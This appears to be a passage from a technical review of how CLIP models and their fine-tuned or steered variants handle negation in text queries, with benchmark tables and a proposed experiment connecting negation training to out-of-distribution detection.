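Here s is the cosine multiplied by CLIP's scale, 1/τ. With a scale of 100, the loss reaches zero at a cosine of −0.009, when the embeddings are almost exactly at right angles. This is a strange target for "a beach" and "a beach with no people", which can describe the same photograph. The loss resembles CLIPN's text semantic-opposite loss, and it helps here too. Removing it lowers accuracy on NegRefCOCOg from 64.55% to 61.82%, a difference of 12 items.

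Omni-NegCLIP trains only the first six of the text encoder's 12 layers and the final projection. When its developer trained one layer at a time, the early layers learned both tasks better than the late ones. This agrees with Quantmeyer and colleagues, who used causal tracing and found that information about "no" starts moving through the sentence in layer 4.

Omni-NegCLIP reports relative gains of up to 52.65% on CC-Neg and 12.50% on NegRefCOCOg, or about 34 and 7 percentage points. The CC-Neg test items come from the same collection as the training data, and on NegRefCOCOg the lead over NegationCLIP is only two or three items per backbone. Omni-NegCLIP also reports better retrieval on COCO than ordinary CLIP, but doesn't test ImageNet classification.

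A detector needs both skills. Alshehri and colleagues' ranking test also requires both, and the four fine-tuned models did little or no better on it than ordinary CLIP.

### Adding a correction to a frozen CLIP

SpaceVLM and CLIPGlasses change how CLIP responds to "no" without fine-tuning its weights. *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLIPGlasses, which adds small trained modules around a frozen CLIP.

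The first module, Lens, takes the text's representations inside CLIP and predicts the embedding of whatever the text negates. For "a beach with no dog", its training target is CLIP's embedding of "This image shows a dog". The second module, Frame, looks at the text and the image and predicts a weight λ between 0 and 1. The corrected score is:

S = (similarity to the whole text) − λ × (similarity to the negated object)

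The subtraction never uses a negative similarity, and a small classifier switches it off for texts without negation.

This design suits mixed queries, because "a beach with no dog" still matches beaches after the correction. Texts that only exclude something are harder. Suppose a cat photograph has cosines of 0.30 with "a cat" and 0.28 with "not a cat", and a tiger photograph has 0.27 and 0.26. With λ = 0.5, the corrected scores for "not a cat" are 0.130 for the cat and 0.125 for the tiger, so the cat still scores higher. The tiger scores higher only if λ exceeds two thirds. At λ = 0.9, for example, the cat scores 0.010 and the tiger 0.017.

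The corrected score still combines the image's cosine similarities to the plain and negated texts. Like the earlier detectors, it can improve on the plain text alone only if "not a cat" adds information or λ varies usefully from image to image.

Xiao and colleagues compared CLIPGlasses with ConCLIP after training both on the same data. Each cell gives the score for CLIPGlasses, then for ConCLIP.

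| Training data | CC-Neg | NegBench four-way questions, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| CC-Neg, 188,000 images | 96.56% / 99.70% | 34.51% / 25.70% |
| NegBench retrieval captions, 5,000 images | 93.36% / 65.91% | 35.90% / 30.61% |

CLIPGlasses transfers better in both directions. Its strongest result is 93.36% on CC-Neg after training on only 5,000 images from elsewhere, where ConCLIP does no better than ordinary CLIP. However, any method that lowers the scores of negated texts does well on CC-Neg, and CLIPGlasses subtracts from those scores by design. On the four-way questions, where lowering those scores isn't enough, it gets 35.90%, only about 10 points better than guessing. That result isn't a clean test of transfer either, since both the training captions and the questions come from NegBench's COCO photographs.

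Because of its switch, CLIPGlasses should hardly affect ordinary classification, and its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 53.87% to 53.28% after training on CC-Neg. It is unclear whether ConCLIP harms classification. Xiao and colleagues measured a larger drop for ConCLIP, to 50.98%, but Park and colleagues found that it raised accuracy with ViT-B/32 from 62.02% to 63.08%. The different starting scores suggest that the groups used different prompts or weights.

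### Checking what the models retrieve

Sammani and colleagues object to the usual retrieval scores because the benchmarks count only one photograph per query as correct, even when others fit, and because recall can hide a collapse such as ConCLIP's. On NegBench's negated COCO queries, they measured a recall@5 of 51% for ConCLIP and 47% for ordinary CLIP, although ConCLIP returns irrelevant pictures for many short negated queries.

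Sammani and colleagues instead have Qwen3-VL judge the scene and the excluded object separately, using yes-or-no questions that a language model writes for each query. Judge models of different sizes largely agree, but they report no comparison with human raters.

The table shows the largest judge's verdicts on each model's first choice for NegBench's COCO queries. CLIP-CC12M is a model that Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned on their synthetic data. The last column is the second result divided by the first.

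| Model | Scene fits | Scene fits and object is absent | Object is absent when the scene fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 47.2% | 40.3% | 85% |
| ConCLIP | 47.2% | 41.6% | 88% |
| NegCLIP | 62.0% | 53.1% | 86% |
| CLIP-CC12M | 49.9% | 43.8% | 88% |

NegCLIP has by far the best combined score, but only because it finds the right scene more often. When the scene is right, it avoids the excluded object hardly more often than ordinary CLIP. Sammani and colleagues attribute NegCLIP's success to varied training captions, which cover attributes and spatial relations as well as negation. A simpler reason may be that NegCLIP was trained on COCO captions, and therefore on this kind of photograph.

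The two models trained on negation avoid the excluded object 2 to 3 points more often. ConCLIP's collapse doesn't show in this test, presumably because long queries contain enough other words to identify the scene.

### A direction for negation

Sammani and colleagues then tested whether the original CLIP's text encoder represents negation. They had a language model negate 4,000 COCO captions in varied wording, and recorded the end marker's vector after each layer of the encoder. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to tell original captions from negated ones. At layer 4, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time for all three CLIP models they tested.

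The classifier's weights define a direction w in the space of these vectors. To steer CLIP, Sammani and colleagues scale w to length one and change the end marker's vector h at every layer:

h becomes (1 − α)h + α‖h‖w

With the chosen α of 0.13, a vector of length 10 shrinks to 8.7 and gains a component of length 1.3 in the negation direction. Larger values of α distort the rest of the query's meaning and lower the scores. The method uses no images and does not change CLIP's weights.

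The high classifier accuracy shows that CLIP detects negation somewhere in the sentence, but not that it applies the negation to the right object. The same direction w also goes into every query, so it doesn't specify what to exclude. Any effect specific to "fridge" has to arise when the later layers process the altered vector.

Sammani and colleagues used their 900 short queries and 25,000 COCO images to isolate the effect of steering. The table shows the share of top-ranked images that satisfied the whole query, according to judge models with 32, 8 and 4 billion parameters.

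| Method | 32B judge | 8B judge | 4B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 44.9% | 46.0% | 46.9% |
| ConCLIP | 30.7% | 31.7% | 30.9% |
| NegCLIP | 46.0% | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| CLIP-CC12M | 53.1% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Steering | 54.3% | 53.7% | 54.0% |

Steering improves on ordinary CLIP by 7 to 9 points. Two of the three judges rate CLIP-CC12M above steering on the first choice, although Sammani and colleagues claim that steering beats every other method. All three judges rate steering highest on the average quality of the top five images. Sammani and colleagues also seem to have picked α by its accuracy on these same queries, which would favour their method a little.

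CLIP-CC12M scores 8 to 10 points higher than ordinary CLIP, which is some of the better evidence that training on synthetic negated captions helps with differently written queries. The cause of the gain is uncertain, though, because the comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on CC12M's original captions. In NegBench's own retrieval test, fine-tuning on the original captions produced most of the gain.

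ConCLIP's failure is clear here. Short queries offer few other words to match, and it falls about 15 points behind ordinary CLIP.

### Unusual images

COCO photographs show everyday scenes, so a model could learn from them which objects usually go together without learning negation. Sammani and colleagues therefore made a test called N-COCO, with queries such as "a book not made of paper" and "a giraffe but not outdoors". For each query, an image generator produced ten pictures that satisfy it, such as a glass book for the first, and ten that violate it. A person reviewed all the pictures.

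Ordinary CLIP's first choice was correct for 60% of queries, compared with 50% for both NegCLIP and CLIP-CC12M, 80% for steering and 0% for ConCLIP. Sammani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on synthetic captions makes models overfit to familiar combinations of images and text.

The test has only ten queries, so the drop from 60% to 50% is a difference of one query, and steering beats ordinary CLIP by only two. When a correct image anywhere in a model's first three choices counted as a success, ordinary CLIP, CLIP-CC12M and steering all scored 90%. Only ConCLIP's failure is large enough to be convincing. A useful version of N-COCO would need hundreds of queries. It would be worth building because "a book not made of paper" requires a model to match an unfamiliar kind of book that the query doesn't describe. A detector faces a similar problem when "not a cat" has to match an animal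 that the prompt doesn't name.

### The experiment that would connect negation and detection

None of the papers on NegBench, NegationCLIP, Omni-NegCLIP, CLIPGlasses or steering uses its model in an OOD detector. Park and colleagues mention CLIPN and LSN as earlier uses of negation, but don't compare NegationCLIP with either. Wang and colleagues don't test CLIPN on a negation benchmark, and their closest test compares dog images with "dog" and "no" dog texts.

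A single experiment could connect the two lines of research. It would start with one CLIP model, keep its image encoder frozen, and train four copies of its text encoder on the same images for the same number of steps:

| | With negation | Control without negation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's contrastive loss | Captions that also mention something absent, as in NegationCLIP | The original captions |
| CLIPN's losses | "A photo without {caption}" | "A photo of {caption}" |

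In the lower row, the two copies would have the same targets and differ only in the template's wording. If the control did equally well, the English negation would contribute nothing to CLIPN. In the upper row, the control would measure how much of any gain comes from further training on captions. Such training accounted for a large part of the improvement in both NegBench's retrieval test and NegationCLIP's results.

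Each copy would then embed the second text for every class in a detector, while the original text encoder embedded the first. For the class "cat", the copies trained with negation would embed "a photo without a cat", and the controls would embed "a photo of a cat". All four detectors would use the same scoring rule, and MaxLogit on the original model would give a baseline for the plain text alone. The OOD images should include lookalikes from NINCO and SSB-hard as well as the usual four sets. Each copy would also need several training runs, because CLIPN's results varied so much between runs.

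CLIPN's two encoders could also be tested on negation benchmarks. CelebA and VALSE suit CLIPN well because each item compares a plain text with its negation, and each encoder can embed one of them. Mixed descriptions such as "a person but no fork" are harder because CLIPN's templates negate the whole caption. One workaround would be to split the description into "a person" and "no fork" and add the two scores.

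The results on the lookalikes would be the most informative. If the copies trained with negation beat their controls on both the lookalikes and CelebA, that would be good evidence that learning "not" improves detection. There would be little reason to use negation-trained encoders for detection if they did better only on CelebA.
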